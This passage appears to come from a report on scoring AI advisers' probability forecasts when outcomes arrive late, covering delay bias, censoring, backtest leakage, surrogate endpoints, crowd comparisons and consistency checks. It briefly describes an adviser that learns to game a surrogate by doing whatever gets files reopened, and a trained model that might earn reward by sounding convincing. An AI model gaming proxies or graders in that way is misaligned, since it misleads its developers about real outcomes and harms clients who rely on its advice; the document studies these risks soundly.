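Even if every client appeals, the results arrive at different times. An insurer may pay quickly once a client sends a missing form, but take months to confirm a refusal. If a developer scores the adviser before the last decisions arrive, the record will contain too high a share of wins. This is delay bias, which distorts a score when some kinds of outcome arrive sooner than others.

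Suppose all 200 clients of the invented adviser file on the same day. After 30 days, the insurers have decided 75% of the appeals that will succeed, but only 25% of those that will fail. (The half-clients in the table are averages.)

| Chance the AI gave | Wins known by day 30 | Losses known by day 30 | Share won so far | Share won in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.5 of 10 | 22.5 of 90 | 25% | 10% |
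| 50% | 22.5 of 30 | 7.5 of 30 | 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 21 of 28 | 3 of 12 | 87.5% | 70% |
| All | 51 of 68 | 33 of 132 | 61% | 34% |

The success rate so far is 61%, nearly twice the true rate. The reliability diagram at day 30 is also wrong. It places the adviser's 90% forecasts almost on the diagonal, although they were much too high. The 50% forecasts were exactly right, but their point is at 75%, which makes the adviser look too cautious. A developer who trusted this diagram would leave the 90% forecasts alone and raise the 50% forecasts to 75%. A client who would spend $600 on an appeal to win $1,000 needs a chance of success above 60% to come out ahead on average. If her true chance is 50% but the adviser now says 75%, she would file and lose $100 on average.

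The size of the distortion is easiest to calculate in odds (wins divided by losses):

odds so far = final odds × (share of wins known / share of losses known)

Here the last factor is 0.75/0.25 = 3, so the odds triple in every group. In the 50% group, for example, the final odds are 1 to 1, but the odds so far are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. On these data, a perfectly calibrated adviser would look too pessimistic, and an adviser that exaggerated the odds would get the best score.

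The bias does not show up in the skill score, which is 0.21 when calculated from the 84 known results and their own base rate, almost the same as the final 0.22. The match is a coincidence, because the same 84 results would have given a skill score of 0.39 if the developer had used the 34% base rate from earlier years as the reference.

Counting the pending appeals as losses has the opposite effect. The success rate becomes 51/200, or 25.5%, and the adviser's skill drops to −0.03. The 25.5% is correct as the rate of wins within 30 days, but it underestimates how many clients will eventually win.

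Epidemiologists face this second error during new outbreaks. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues, 2015) explains that dividing the deaths so far by the cases so far understates the risk of dying, since some current patients will die later. The faster the outbreak grows, the larger the error. In the paper's illustration, each death is recorded three weeks after the case, and cases double every two weeks. Cases therefore grow by a factor of 2^(3/2), or about 2.8, during those three weeks, which makes the estimated risk about 2.8 times too low. Scores for an AI adviser that is gaining users quickly have the same problem, because most of its advice is too recent to have produced a result.

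### Waiting for complete groups

The simplest fix is to score only cases that are old enough. If insurers always decide within 120 days, the developer can score everyone who filed at least 120 days ago, but must leave out everyone who filed more recently, including people who already have an answer.

Selecting appeals by the date of the decision would bring the bias back. Suppose half of all appeals succeed, wins take one month, losses take three, and the number of new clients doubles every month. This month's wins come from clients who filed a month ago, while its losses come from clients who filed three months ago, when there were a quarter as many new clients. Wins outnumber losses by four to one, so the success rate appears to be 80%.

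Waiting requires only an assumption about how long to wait, so it is the best choice for a final score. But the results are always out of date. Online advertisers have the same problem with purchases that follow a click. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) reports that in data from the advertising company Criteo, almost 59% of purchases and other desired actions came on the first day and the rest were spread over a long period. A company that waited 30 days for complete records would be training its model on clicks at least 30 days old.

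### Modelling the delay together with the outcome

Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, found a way to use recent records without treating every pending case as a failure. A purchase can come up to a month after someone sees an advertisement, and nobody ever notifies the advertiser that a person has decided not to buy. Chapelle therefore estimates two things for each click: the probability p that it will lead to a purchase, and the rate λ at which purchases arrive if they are going to. The model assigns these probabilities to what the advertiser sees:

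purchase after d days: p × λe^(−λd)

no purchase after a days: (1 − p) + p × e^(−λa)

The first line is, strictly speaking, a probability density, since d can be any length of time. The second line adds the probability that a person will never buy to the probability that they will buy but haven't yet. Training adjusts p and λ to make the whole record as likely as possible.

Suppose an insurer pays successful claimants after 30 days on average and never writes to the others. A client starts with a 50% chance. After 30 days without a letter, her chance is

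0.5e^(−1) / (0.5 + 0.5e^(−1)) = 27%

After 90 days it is 5%. The model therefore treats a short wait without a reported outcome as weak evidence of failure and a long wait as strong evidence, so the developer doesn't have to choose a day when pending cases start to count as failures.

*Display advertising* (Safari, Altman and Loughin, 2017) lists the model's assumptions. The chance of a purchase must not change over time, a purchase can never be undone, and nearly all purchases must happen within a fixed window. Delays must also follow the exponential curve in the formulas, which the Criteo data don't fit well. If purchases followed a single exponential curve and 59% arrived on the first day, only about 0.2% would still be outstanding after a week. Chapelle's model gives different kinds of click different rates, which helps, but a developer should compare the assumed curve with completed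 cases before relying on it.

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, drop the fixed curve. They divide the waiting period into intervals and learn what share of purchases arrives in each. Their method depends on a simple identity:

success rate so far = final success rate × share of successes that have arrived

For the 200 appeals, this is 25.5% = 34% × 75%. But 25.5% is also 51% × 50%, so we can't tell from early results alone whether the success rate is low or payment is slow. We also need data from older cases. Li and colleagues therefore train their model to estimate how likely a purchase is from recent clicks, each checked once after a short wait. They use late purchases only to estimate how long purchases take, after correcting for the number of promising clicks on each earlier date. Without that correction, a growing business's data would contain too many short delays, much like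 the insurer's month of 80% wins.

In a live test on the advertising system of the video app Kwai, the method raised purchases and similar actions by about 2% and revenue by 1.9% over the existing system. The gain is small, but advertisers measure it on billions of requests a day. An insurance adviser with 200 clients could not estimate delays nearly as precisely. It would also need two delay curves, one for wins and one for losses, because insurers announce both.

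### Weighting the results that have arrived

If the developer already knows the delays, weighting is easier. Suppose earlier appeals show that insurers announce 75% of wins and 25% of losses within 30 days. Dividing each count by its share gives the final totals:

wins: 51/0.75 = 68

losses: 33/0.25 = 132

This is inverse probability weighting again, using the probability of an early answer instead of the probability of filing. Each known win counts 1.33 times and each known loss counts four times. With these weights, the squared errors add up to 35, and the Brier score returns to 35/200 = 0.175.

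The weights are accurate only if the shares used to calculate them are accurate. If the insurers have hired more staff and now announce half of all losses within 30 days, the developer will see 66 losses and estimate 66/0.25 = 264. Adding the 68 wins gives 332 appeals from only 200 clients, so the developer can tell that something is wrong. But this check doesn't catch every error. Suppose 102 clients will win and 98 will lose, and the insurers have announced half of the wins and about a third of the losses. The developer still sees 51 wins and 33 losses, and the weighted total is still 200, but the estimated success rate is 34% when the true rate is 51%.

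The shares may also differ between kinds of claim, and if they do, each kind needs its own weights. Weighting also magnifies the effect of chance, because each early loss counts as four. The count of 33 commonly varies by about five in either direction by chance, which changes the estimated losses by 20. If insurers never announce losses in the first month, no weight can account for them.

The censored Brier score, the best-known weighted score in medicine, instead weights each case by its chance of still being under observation, whatever its outcome. Graf and colleagues (1999) introduced it in *Assessment and comparison of prognostic classification schemes for survival data* to score forecasts of how long patients would survive when some patients had left the study early. Statisticians call those patients' records censored because they show only that the event had not happened by a certain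 day.

Suppose the adviser forecasts the chance that a decision will arrive within 90 days, and clients gradually stop answering messages. After 30 days, 80% still answer, and after 90 days, 50% do.

| What the developer knows | Weight |
|---|---|
| The decision came on day 30 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 |
| The client was still waiting on day 90 | 1/0.5 = 2 |
| The client was waiting on day 40, then stopped answering | 0 |

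Weighting lets the clients who stay in contact represent those who don't. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (2019) shows that, with the right weights, the expected score equals the score from complete data.

This score couldn't have corrected the problem with the 200 appeals at day 30. All the clients filed on the same day, so the developer had observed nobody for longer than 30 days and had no cases with longer follow-up to represent the rest. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) prove in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* that such scores can identify the right forecast only over periods for which some cases remain under observation. The developer therefore had to take the 0.75 and 0.25 from earlier appeals.

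Jonkers and colleagues also require that, among cases with the same recorded characteristics, losing contact is unrelated to the outcome. A client who has just lost her case may well ignore a message from the adviser that encouraged her to file. Lillelund, Qi and Greiner (2025), in *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models*, give the example of cancer patients whose advanced tumours make them more likely both to relapse and to drop out of a study. If the records don't include tumour grade, the patients who remain are healthier than the dropouts they are used to represent.

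In simulations where the true outcomes were known, Lillelund and colleagues found that the usual weighted score became less accurate as the link between dropping out and the event grew stronger. Its accuracy fell quickly once more than about 80% of the cases were censored. Their alternative score estimates the missing event times from an assumed relationship between dropping out and the event, which the evaluator has to choose without seeing the missing outcomes. It reduced the error by 12–16% on average across 12 datasets, a useful but modest gain.

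An evaluator's weights shouldn't depend on the forecasts being scored. Jonkers and colleagues found that when a score took its weights from the forecast itself, it could rank a worse forecast above the true one. An adviser's own estimate of how slowly insurers send refusals is therefore a poor source of weights for grading that adviser.

### Bounds for outcomes that never arrive

Some clients never report back, however long the evaluator waits, but the evaluator can still calculate the lowest and highest possible success rates. Suppose 40 clients heard "90%" and eight of them disappear. Of the other 32, 24 won and eight lost. The success rate is 60% (24/40) if all the missing clients lost and 80% (32/40) if they all won. Both are below 90%, so the adviser overstated this group's success rate whatever happened to the missing eight.

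Bounds are much less useful when many results are missing. At day 30, with 116 of the 200 appeals pending, the final success rate could be anywhere from 25.5% to 83.5%.

In the Kenyan clinic trial, researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. Agweyu and colleagues left them out of the analysis because so few outcomes were missing. That is about 1% of the patients, but treatment failure was also rare, so 90 missing patients is a large number next to 196 known failures. Including them gives these limits:

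| Assumption about the missing patients | Failures with AI | Failures without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the trial | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | +0.2 points |
| Only the control group's failed | 102 of 4,754 (2.1%) | 123 of 4,683 (2.6%) | −0.5 points |
| Only the AI group's failed | 163 of 4,754 (3.4%) | 94 of 4,683 (2.0%) | +1.4 points |

The range is lopsided because more patients are missing from the AI group. These differences leave out the trial's adjustment for clinics and clinicians, so they show how much the missing patients could matter but don't replace the main result.

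Neither extreme is believable, because each would require every missing patient in one group to have failed treatment and none in the other. If 10% of the missing patients in both groups had failed, about five times the usual rate, the difference would still be about 0.2 points. However, if patients dropped out independently, an imbalance as large as 61 to 29 would occur by chance in only about one in a thousand trials. The patients didn't know whether their clinician was using the AI, so the AI is unlikely to have made them drop out. More likely, some clinics had patients who were harder to reach, and the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics.

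The best remedy is to lose contact with fewer people. When the research assistants couldn't reach a patient, they phoned every day, in some cases for weeks after the outcome was due. A developer who sends a single automated message will have far more missing results and correspondingly wider bounds.

### When the outcome itself changes

An outcome can also change after it is first reported. The US government normally publishes its first estimate of a quarter's gross domestic product (GDP) about a month after the quarter ends, then revises it several times, sometimes years later. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that growth will exceed 2%, and the first estimate is 2.2% but a later one is 1.8%. The forecast's Brier score is 0.09 using the first estimate and 0.49 using the later one.

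An evaluator who chooses afterwards which published figure to score against can therefore make the same forecast look good or bad. *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001) provides snapshots, or "vintages", of the main American economic statistics as they stood in each quarter. Researchers can use these to score every forecast against the same kind of figure, such as the first published value, and to see what a forecaster could have known at the time.

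Both uses matter when someone compares a new method with old forecasts. In the working paper *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, Croushore and Stark note that economists often tested new models on the latest revised figures, and occasionally compared the errors with those of real forecasts made at the time. This gave the new model an unfair advantage, because its builders had already seen how the data turned out. The Philadelphia Fed, where Croushore and Stark worked, regularly surveys professional forecasters. It now publishes its *Forecast Error Statistics for the Survey of Professional Forecasters* with the forecasts and the published values behind them, so anyone can check which figures it used.

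No version of a GDP figure is right for every purpose. The first estimate is available soonest, and markets and governments react to it. A later estimate uses better data, but statisticians may have changed the definition of GDP since the forecasts were made, in which case the estimate measures something nobody was forecasting. The evaluator has to choose one version and write it into the resolution rule before any figures appear.

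Insurance decisions can change too. An insurer may refuse an appeal in March, and an independent reviewer may overturn the refusal in July. The client probably cares about whether she finally gets the money, but if the rule counts the insurer's first written decision, the adviser's 70% was a forecast of a different event.

### When the model is gone before the results arrive

The developer may have replaced the model by the time the last appeals are decided. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to ChatGPT within days, while an appeal filed on that model's advice could easily have taken months. Results can take a long time to publish even when the outcomes are known quickly. The Kenyan clinics enrolled their last patients in July 2025 and followed each for 14 days, but the journal didn't accept the paper until June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" because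 newer models are likely to perform differently.

A developer can use the base rate and the usual delays from old results to test any later model, because they depend mainly on the insurers. The finding that an adviser overstates its highest percentages is less likely to apply to a new model, which may have been trained differently.

A developer can shorten the wait by asking the new model to forecast appeals that are still pending, since their results will arrive sooner than those of appeals filed today. At day 30, 116 appeals are pending, but only 17 of them (15%) will succeed, because the insurers have already announced most of the wins. A new model that forecasts the usual 34% for every appeal would therefore look far too optimistic. To make the test fair, the developer should tell the model how long each appeal has been waiting and compare its score with that of a constant 15% forecast.

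### Why fast feedback favours short-term advice

Delays do more damage when the developer uses early results to decide what the adviser should recommend. Suppose the adviser can tell clients to phone their insurer or to send a written appeal. Phoning works 50% of the time, and insurers who agree usually do so during the call, while other clients are left waiting for an answer. Written appeals work 60% of the time, but payment is slow and most refusals come quickly. Early results could therefore lead the developer to favor phoning, even though written appeals succeed more often.

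| Advice | Wins known by day 30 | Losses known by day 30 | Success rate so far | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone the insurer | 75% | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| Send a written appeal | 25% | 75% | 33% | 60% |

The better advice looks less than half as good. Counting pending cases as losses doesn't help, since phoning then scores 37.5% and writing 15%. If the developer retrains the adviser on these results every month, it will learn to recommend phoning. Fewer clients will then write, so there will be fewer late successes to correct the mistake. The same can happen to any advice whose drawbacks come before its benefits, such as taking a course or starting a treatment with early side effects.

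*Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) analyses this reversal mathematically. In a bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses between options and learns only from the results of the options it picks. The paper's solution is to try all the remaining options equally often, and to drop one only when its results are clearly worse even after allowing for what the missing results might be.

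The drawback is a long wait. If delays are unrelated to success, the extra loss in their guarantee depends on the median delay, the time by which half of the results have arrived. If good and bad results arrive at different speeds, it depends on a much later time, which gets later still as the options get closer in quality. When the best option is ten percentage points better than the next, as writing is here, it is the time by which 97.5% of results have arrived. The last few results matter because they could close much of the gap if they all went one way.

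*Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Han, 2026) shows that the program needs enough results from the worse options, somewhat more than 90% of them for a gap of ten points. It doesn't need to wait for results from the best option, even if some never arrive. So if the developer keeps both recommendations in use, slow payments from written appeals need not delay the decision. Slow refusals from phone calls will still delay it, and only half of all phone results are in by day 30.

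## What can stand in for an outcome that has not arrived?

A developer who has to choose between two versions of an adviser this week can't wait months for insurers to decide. There are quicker ways to get a score. The developer can test the adviser on old cases, measure something that happens early, compare its forecasts with other people's, or check whether its forecasts contradict each other. Each method puts an assumption in place of the missing outcome. (So did the simulated purchases that Liang and colleagues used to train their shopping chatbots, which relied on a model's guess about what would happen.)

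### Old cases with known answers

In a backtest, a model forecasts past events as if from an earlier date. The developer could take 200 appeals that insurers decided last year, remove the decisions, and score the model's forecasts the same day. This works only if the model knows nothing about what happened after the pretended date. Researchers call it temporal leakage when later information gets in, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes several ways this can happen.

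Sometimes a question's inclusion in a dataset reveals its answer. Suppose that in December 2026 a developer collects questions that already have answers, including "Will the insurer pay this claim before 2030?" Nobody can confirm a "no" until 2030, so the question is there only because the insurer has paid. The paper found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another could be answered without forecasting for this reason. The developer can avoid this by keeping only questions for which either answer could have been confirmed by the time of collection.

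Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related fault, because reporters seldom cover it when something doesn't happen, as expected. One such question, which nobody would have thought to ask in advance, was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Even weak classifiers correctly answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the dataset containing that question.

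Forecasting systems also search the web, and limiting the search by date doesn't reliably keep later knowledge out. Some pages have the wrong date, and others have changed since publication. Even with correct dates, a search engine may rank old pages by what later turned out to matter. In one test, a search for "wuhan" limited to results from before December 2018 prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic.

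The model's memory is harder to inspect. Developers publish a training cutoff, the date at which a model's knowledge supposedly ends, but they mean it as guidance for users. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023. When the researchers told the model that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date for a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. The answer may have been a guess, since the visit was already under discussion in October. Using a model's release date as the limit is safer, but it leaves few settled questions for testing a new model.

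Memory is probably a smaller danger for the insurance adviser than for election forecasts, because insurers' letters to clients are private. Leaks are more likely to come from the client's file, for instance if someone added a note after the decision. Old files also cover only people who appealed, so a backtest does not correct for selective outcomes.

### Memory or recent knowledge?

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier events, it presumably remembers some of the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check can flag a model that remembers none of them. They scored five leading models on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, and split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half.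 Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd's forecast.

The models could not have memorised those outcomes, but they had more recent background knowledge for the earlier questions, which any forecaster is entitled to use. Legitimate knowledge and memorised answers both depend on the distance from the cutoff, so the scores alone can't separate them, however many questions the developer adds. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a backtest is free of memorised answers either.

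A faint memory can distort the score a good deal. Suppose the adviser would honestly have given a client a 40% chance, and she won. Its squared error would have been 0.6² = 0.36. If a trace of the outcome pulls the forecast halfway to the truth, the adviser says 70% and the error falls to 0.3² = 0.09. Full memory would have removed 0.36, and half the signal has already removed 0.27, or 75% of it. If w is the share of the distance to the truth that memory covers,

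error that remains = (1 − w)² × honest error

inflation of the score = w(2 − w) × honest error

With w at 0.3, the inflation is already 51% of the maximum. The formula also shows that leakage matters most when the result was a surprise. If the honest forecast had been 90% and the client won, its error would have been only 0.01, so memory could hardly have reduced it.

To correct the score, the developer needs information from outside the backtest, such as a reliable cutoff date for the training data. The model's legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as events get further from the training data, but its memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so if scores suddenly get worse at that date, this indicates leakage. The size of the change measures leakage only near the cutoff, and applying that estimate to older questions requires a further assumption.

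The other source is a control model that can't have seen any of the outcomes. With invented Brier scores, the calculation looks like this:

| | Events before the tested model's cutoff | Events after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model being tested | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Clean control | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The control remembered none of the outcomes, but its score still got worse by 0.02. The tested model's score got worse by 0.03 more than that, and this difference is the estimated leak. The tested model's corrected score on the earlier events is therefore 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18. The control doesn't have to be as good as the tested model, but it must benefit equally from recent knowledge. When Zhang and Stadie tested a Qwen model with GPT-5 as the control, they found no significant leak. When they used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo instead, the estimate rose to 0.055, probably because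 it couldn't make use of recent knowledge.

They also tested the methods in a case where they knew the truth. They trained two copies of one model on the same 95 million tokens, including articles about 988 forecasting questions, but only one copy's articles stated the outcomes. The informed copy's advantage grew steadily with the number of articles per question, from nothing at zero to 0.063 at 64. The cutoff method found a jump of 0.052 in the informed copy and 0.012 in the other. The method identified the right copy but overstated the leak, which averaged 0.024 per question. One reason for the overstatement is that most of the articles reported a "no", which led the informed copy to predict "no" more often and made it less accurate on later questions.

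The evidence of leakage in current models is limited. Four leading models showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs when the researchers compared them with models from other companies. One of the four, GPT-5.5, showed a jump of 0.078 when the researchers instead compared it with forecasts that related OpenAI models had made in real time. The comparisons between companies could not reliably detect leaks smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11. The invented adviser's entire lead over the base rate is 0.049, so a leak that large could go unnoticed.

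### Early signs of success

A surrogate is an early measurement used in place of the final outcome, such as tumour size in place of survival. In the Kenyan clinics, physicians' ratings of the notes could be a surrogate for patients' recovery. For an appeal, the developer might record whether the insurer reopens the file within a month. This seems like a sensible early grade if insurers pay reopened claims far more often than others.

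Correlation isn't enough, though. In the example below, the developer randomly gives each of 200 new clients one of two recommendations, to collect the doctor's evidence before writing or to write today and send the evidence later.

| Advice | File within a month | Clients | Eventually paid | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence first | Reopened | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Evidence first | Not reopened | 50 | 10 | 20% |
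| Write today | Reopened | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| Write today | Not reopened | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Under both kinds of advice, insurers pay reopened claims more often than claims that aren't reopened. Advice to write today gets more files reopened, but it leads to 34 payments, compared with 40 under the other advice, because insurers decide some claims before the evidence arrives.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition that rules this out. Once we know the surrogate, the advice must tell us nothing more about the outcome:

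P(paid | early sign, advice) = P(paid | early sign)

The condition fails here because a reopened file leads to payment 60% of the time under one recommendation and 40% under the other. The recommendation affects payment through the quality of the evidence as well as through whether the file is reopened. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for medical researchers, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

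*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that regulators approved because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which were associated with a higher risk of death from heart disease. Later trials linked the drug to a significantly higher risk of cardiac death.

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) reduces the danger by combining several early signs. The method uses older cases with known outcomes to predict the final result from all the signs together. It then compares the average prediction, called the surrogate index, between people who did and didn't receive the treatment. An index built from a single sign can be badly wrong. If past clients had all collected their evidence first, the developer would predict 80 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.2 = 52 payments for those who write today, when the true number is 34. Recording whether the doctor's letter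 was in the file when the insurer reopened it would probably remove much of that error.

The index requires three assumptions. The treatment must be random, or as good as random once we account for what we knew about people beforehand. The early signs must satisfy Prentice's condition. And the link between early signs and final results must be the same in the old cases as in the new ones, which it won't be if insurers have since changed their rules. The data can't test these assumptions until some final outcomes arrive for the new cases.

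Athey and colleagues tried the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. A randomised trial in Riverside had followed people for nine years and found that the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the long-term Riverside results and built an index from 13,725 people in three other places.

| Data from Riverside | Average effect so far | Effect predicted by the index |
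|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| First 6 months | 8.7 points | 3.3 points |
| First 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| Full nine years | 6.4 points | – |

Anyone who extended the trend from the first 18 months would have estimated nearly twice the actual benefit, because the effect faded later. The index came close to the true figure seven and a half years early. But only the nine-year results could show that 18 months of data were enough and three months were not. The researchers therefore propose building a library of indices that have worked for particular kinds of programme, but no such library exists for AI advice.

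Internet companies have the most practice at predicting long-term outcomes from early data, because they run thousands of short experiments and care about effects months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. They largely agreed that an effect rarely changes direction between the short and the long run, and that the early value of the outcome itself is often hard to beat as a surrogate. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2023) found that conclusions from 14 days of data at Netflix agreed with those from 63 days about 95% of the time. However, the early data identified only 65–79% of the clear improvements found in the later data. If most changes have no clear effect, high agreement is easy to reach, just as Finley's tornado forecasts could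 be right 96.6% of the time because tornadoes are rare.

The reversals that do occur tend to involve content quality, which is worrying for anyone grading advice. Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

Workshop participants also warned about gaming. Suppose a company finds that people who visit on day 7 tend to still be using its product on day 60, and starts sending everybody a notification every seven days. Visits on day 7 will rise, but they will no longer predict day-60 use the way they did. A developer who trains the insurance adviser on reopened files risks the same problem, because the adviser will learn to do whatever gets files reopened.

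### The crowd's forecast as a provisional answer

If a market or a panel of forecasters has already put a probability on an event, the developer can score the adviser immediately by the squared distance between the two probabilities. If the crowd is exactly right, this distance ranks advisers correctly, because it is the only part of the expected Brier score that they can change. It also removes the luck in how each event turns out. Suppose the true chance in every case is 70%, and one adviser says 70% while another says 60%. Their Brier scores differ by 0.01 on average. Scoring against a correct crowd would show that gap on the first question, whereas it takes about 340 independent outcomes for the gap to reach twice its standard error.

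But the crowd may be wrong. If experienced appeals lawyers put a client's chances at 65% and the adviser says 90%, the adviser gets a poor provisional score. That would have been a fair warning about this adviser's highest forecasts, but an adviser that had noticed something the lawyers missed would get the same score. If the lawyers and the adviser both overlook a new rule at the insurer, their forecasts will agree and the adviser will score very well.

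ForecastBench has used crowd forecasts in this way for unresolved questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that a system can get a perfect score just by repeating the market price. The paper suggests instead measuring how far a system beats the crowd, and even showing it the crowd's forecast first. This tests skill better but requires the real outcomes. The crowd's forecast is most useful while advisers are clearly worse than the crowd, because moving closer to it will then usually improve their forecasts. An individual insurance claim has no market, so the developer would also have to pay a panel.

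### Forecasts that contradict each other

Consistency tests need neither outcomes nor other forecasters. If the adviser tells a client in one conversation that she has a 60% chance of winning, and in another that she has a 60% chance of losing, at least one figure must be wrong. By those figures, 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if she wins, and also for one that pays $1 if she loses. Someone who sold the adviser both tickets would collect $1.20, pay out $1 whatever happened, and keep 20 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

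Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a general test in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, building on work by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr. They wrote ten kinds of check and measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee from it. One check concerns conditional forecasts. If the adviser puts the chance that the insurer reopens a file at 50%, and the chance of payment after reopening at 60%, it should put the chance of both at 30%.

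Violations of this conditional check had a correlation of 0.92 with the forecasters' Brier scores on questions from prediction markets, and 0.71 on questions written from news articles, so more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The simpler check that "yes" and "no" add up to 100% was a much weaker guide to accuracy, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 respectively. The researchers tested only a small set of models, all from 2024 or earlier, and stronger models tend to be better at both consistency and forecasting.

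Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a similar pattern in 15 models that forecast the next day's stock returns. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents to 20 cents per dollar staked, while the Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216. The models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91. Consistency tests can therefore separate models with nearly equal Brier scores, but a hundredfold difference in consistency corresponded to only a small difference in accuracy. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make a model's forecasts ten times less consistent.

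By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models did very well on two simple checks. The difference may come from how the questions were asked. Andrews and Sarkar put each question in a separate session, as different users would, whereas a model that sees related outcomes side by side can easily make its forecasts for them consistent.

A consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of one who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Someone who always says 50% passes several of the checks by Paleka and colleagues. If the insurance adviser told its most hopeful clients that they had a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of losing, it would pass the simplest check too, because the two numbers add up to 100%, even though each is off by 20 points.

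Making forecasts consistent doesn't necessarily make them accurate, either. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, they saw no reliable gain in accuracy. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, compared several ways of doing this for a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search:

| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Change in contradictions among outcomes of which exactly one must happen |
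|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent numbers | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask a language model to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Train a model to reconcile the forecasts and their reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction were less accurate than simple averaging. The trained model did best because it had the forecaster's reasoning for each number. Without it, the model's improvement shrank to 2.7%. A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but working out which number to change requires evidence about the case.

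Training a model on real outcomes may also make it more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites an experiment in which such training reduced a model's contradictions, although nobody had trained it to be consistent.

### Choosing a substitute

| Substitute | Time to a score | Main cost | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest | Hours | Collecting old cases and removing later information | The model has no trace of what happened next |
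| Surrogate | Days to months | A randomised comparison, and older cases with final results | The advice affects the result only through the early signs |
| Crowd forecast | Minutes if one exists | Paying a panel for private questions | The crowd is closer to the truth than the adviser |
| Consistency test | Minutes | Asking the model many related questions | Forecasts that fit together are also accurate |

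For the insurance adviser's percentages, a backtest on the developer's own records is probably the best choice, because it uses insurers' real decisions and would have exposed the inflated 90%. Consistency tests are easy enough to run on every new version, but passing them means little. There are no old cases for comparing two recommendations that nobody has tried, so the developer will need a randomised comparison judged by early signs, and should then keep following those clients until the insurers decide. The workshop participants agreed that even a few long experiments are often worth running, since a company can't tell whether its surrogate works without checking it against some final outcomes.

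## What have training and ranking on resolved outcomes achieved?

Once outcomes are known, a developer can use them to train the next model as well as to grade the last one. RLHF rewards a model for answers that raters like, while outcome-based training calculates the reward with a proper scoring rule. An adviser that promises a client that she will win therefore gets a poor reward if she loses, however much she liked the promise.

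### From an old event to a reward

Training would be very slow if a model had to wait months for each reward. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) avoid the wait by using events that have already resolved and hiding the answers from the model. They took news articles published up to a chosen date and used them to generate yes-or-no questions about the following days or weeks. The model in training, Qwen3-32B, could read only articles from before that date. It reasoned about each question and then gave a probability. A second AI model looked up the answer in later articles.

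The second model never saw the forecasts, so the first could not earn a reward by sounding convincing. Liang and his co-authors used the same safeguard by keeping the shopping conversation out of the world model's prompt. The second model can still get answers wrong. If it tends to miss events and record "no", for example, the first model will learn to make forecasts that are too low.

Qwen3-32B made four separate forecasts for each question. Each forecast earned a reward based on the logarithmic score, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. Training then compared the four:

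advantage = forecast's reward − average reward of the group

A positive advantage makes the reasoning behind that forecast more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the insurance adviser makes four different forecasts for one client:

| Forecast | Advantage if she wins | Advantage if she loses | Average if 75% of such clients win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.61 | +0.78 | −0.27 |
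| 50% | −0.10 | +0.45 | +0.03 |
| 70% | +0.23 | −0.06 | +0.16 |
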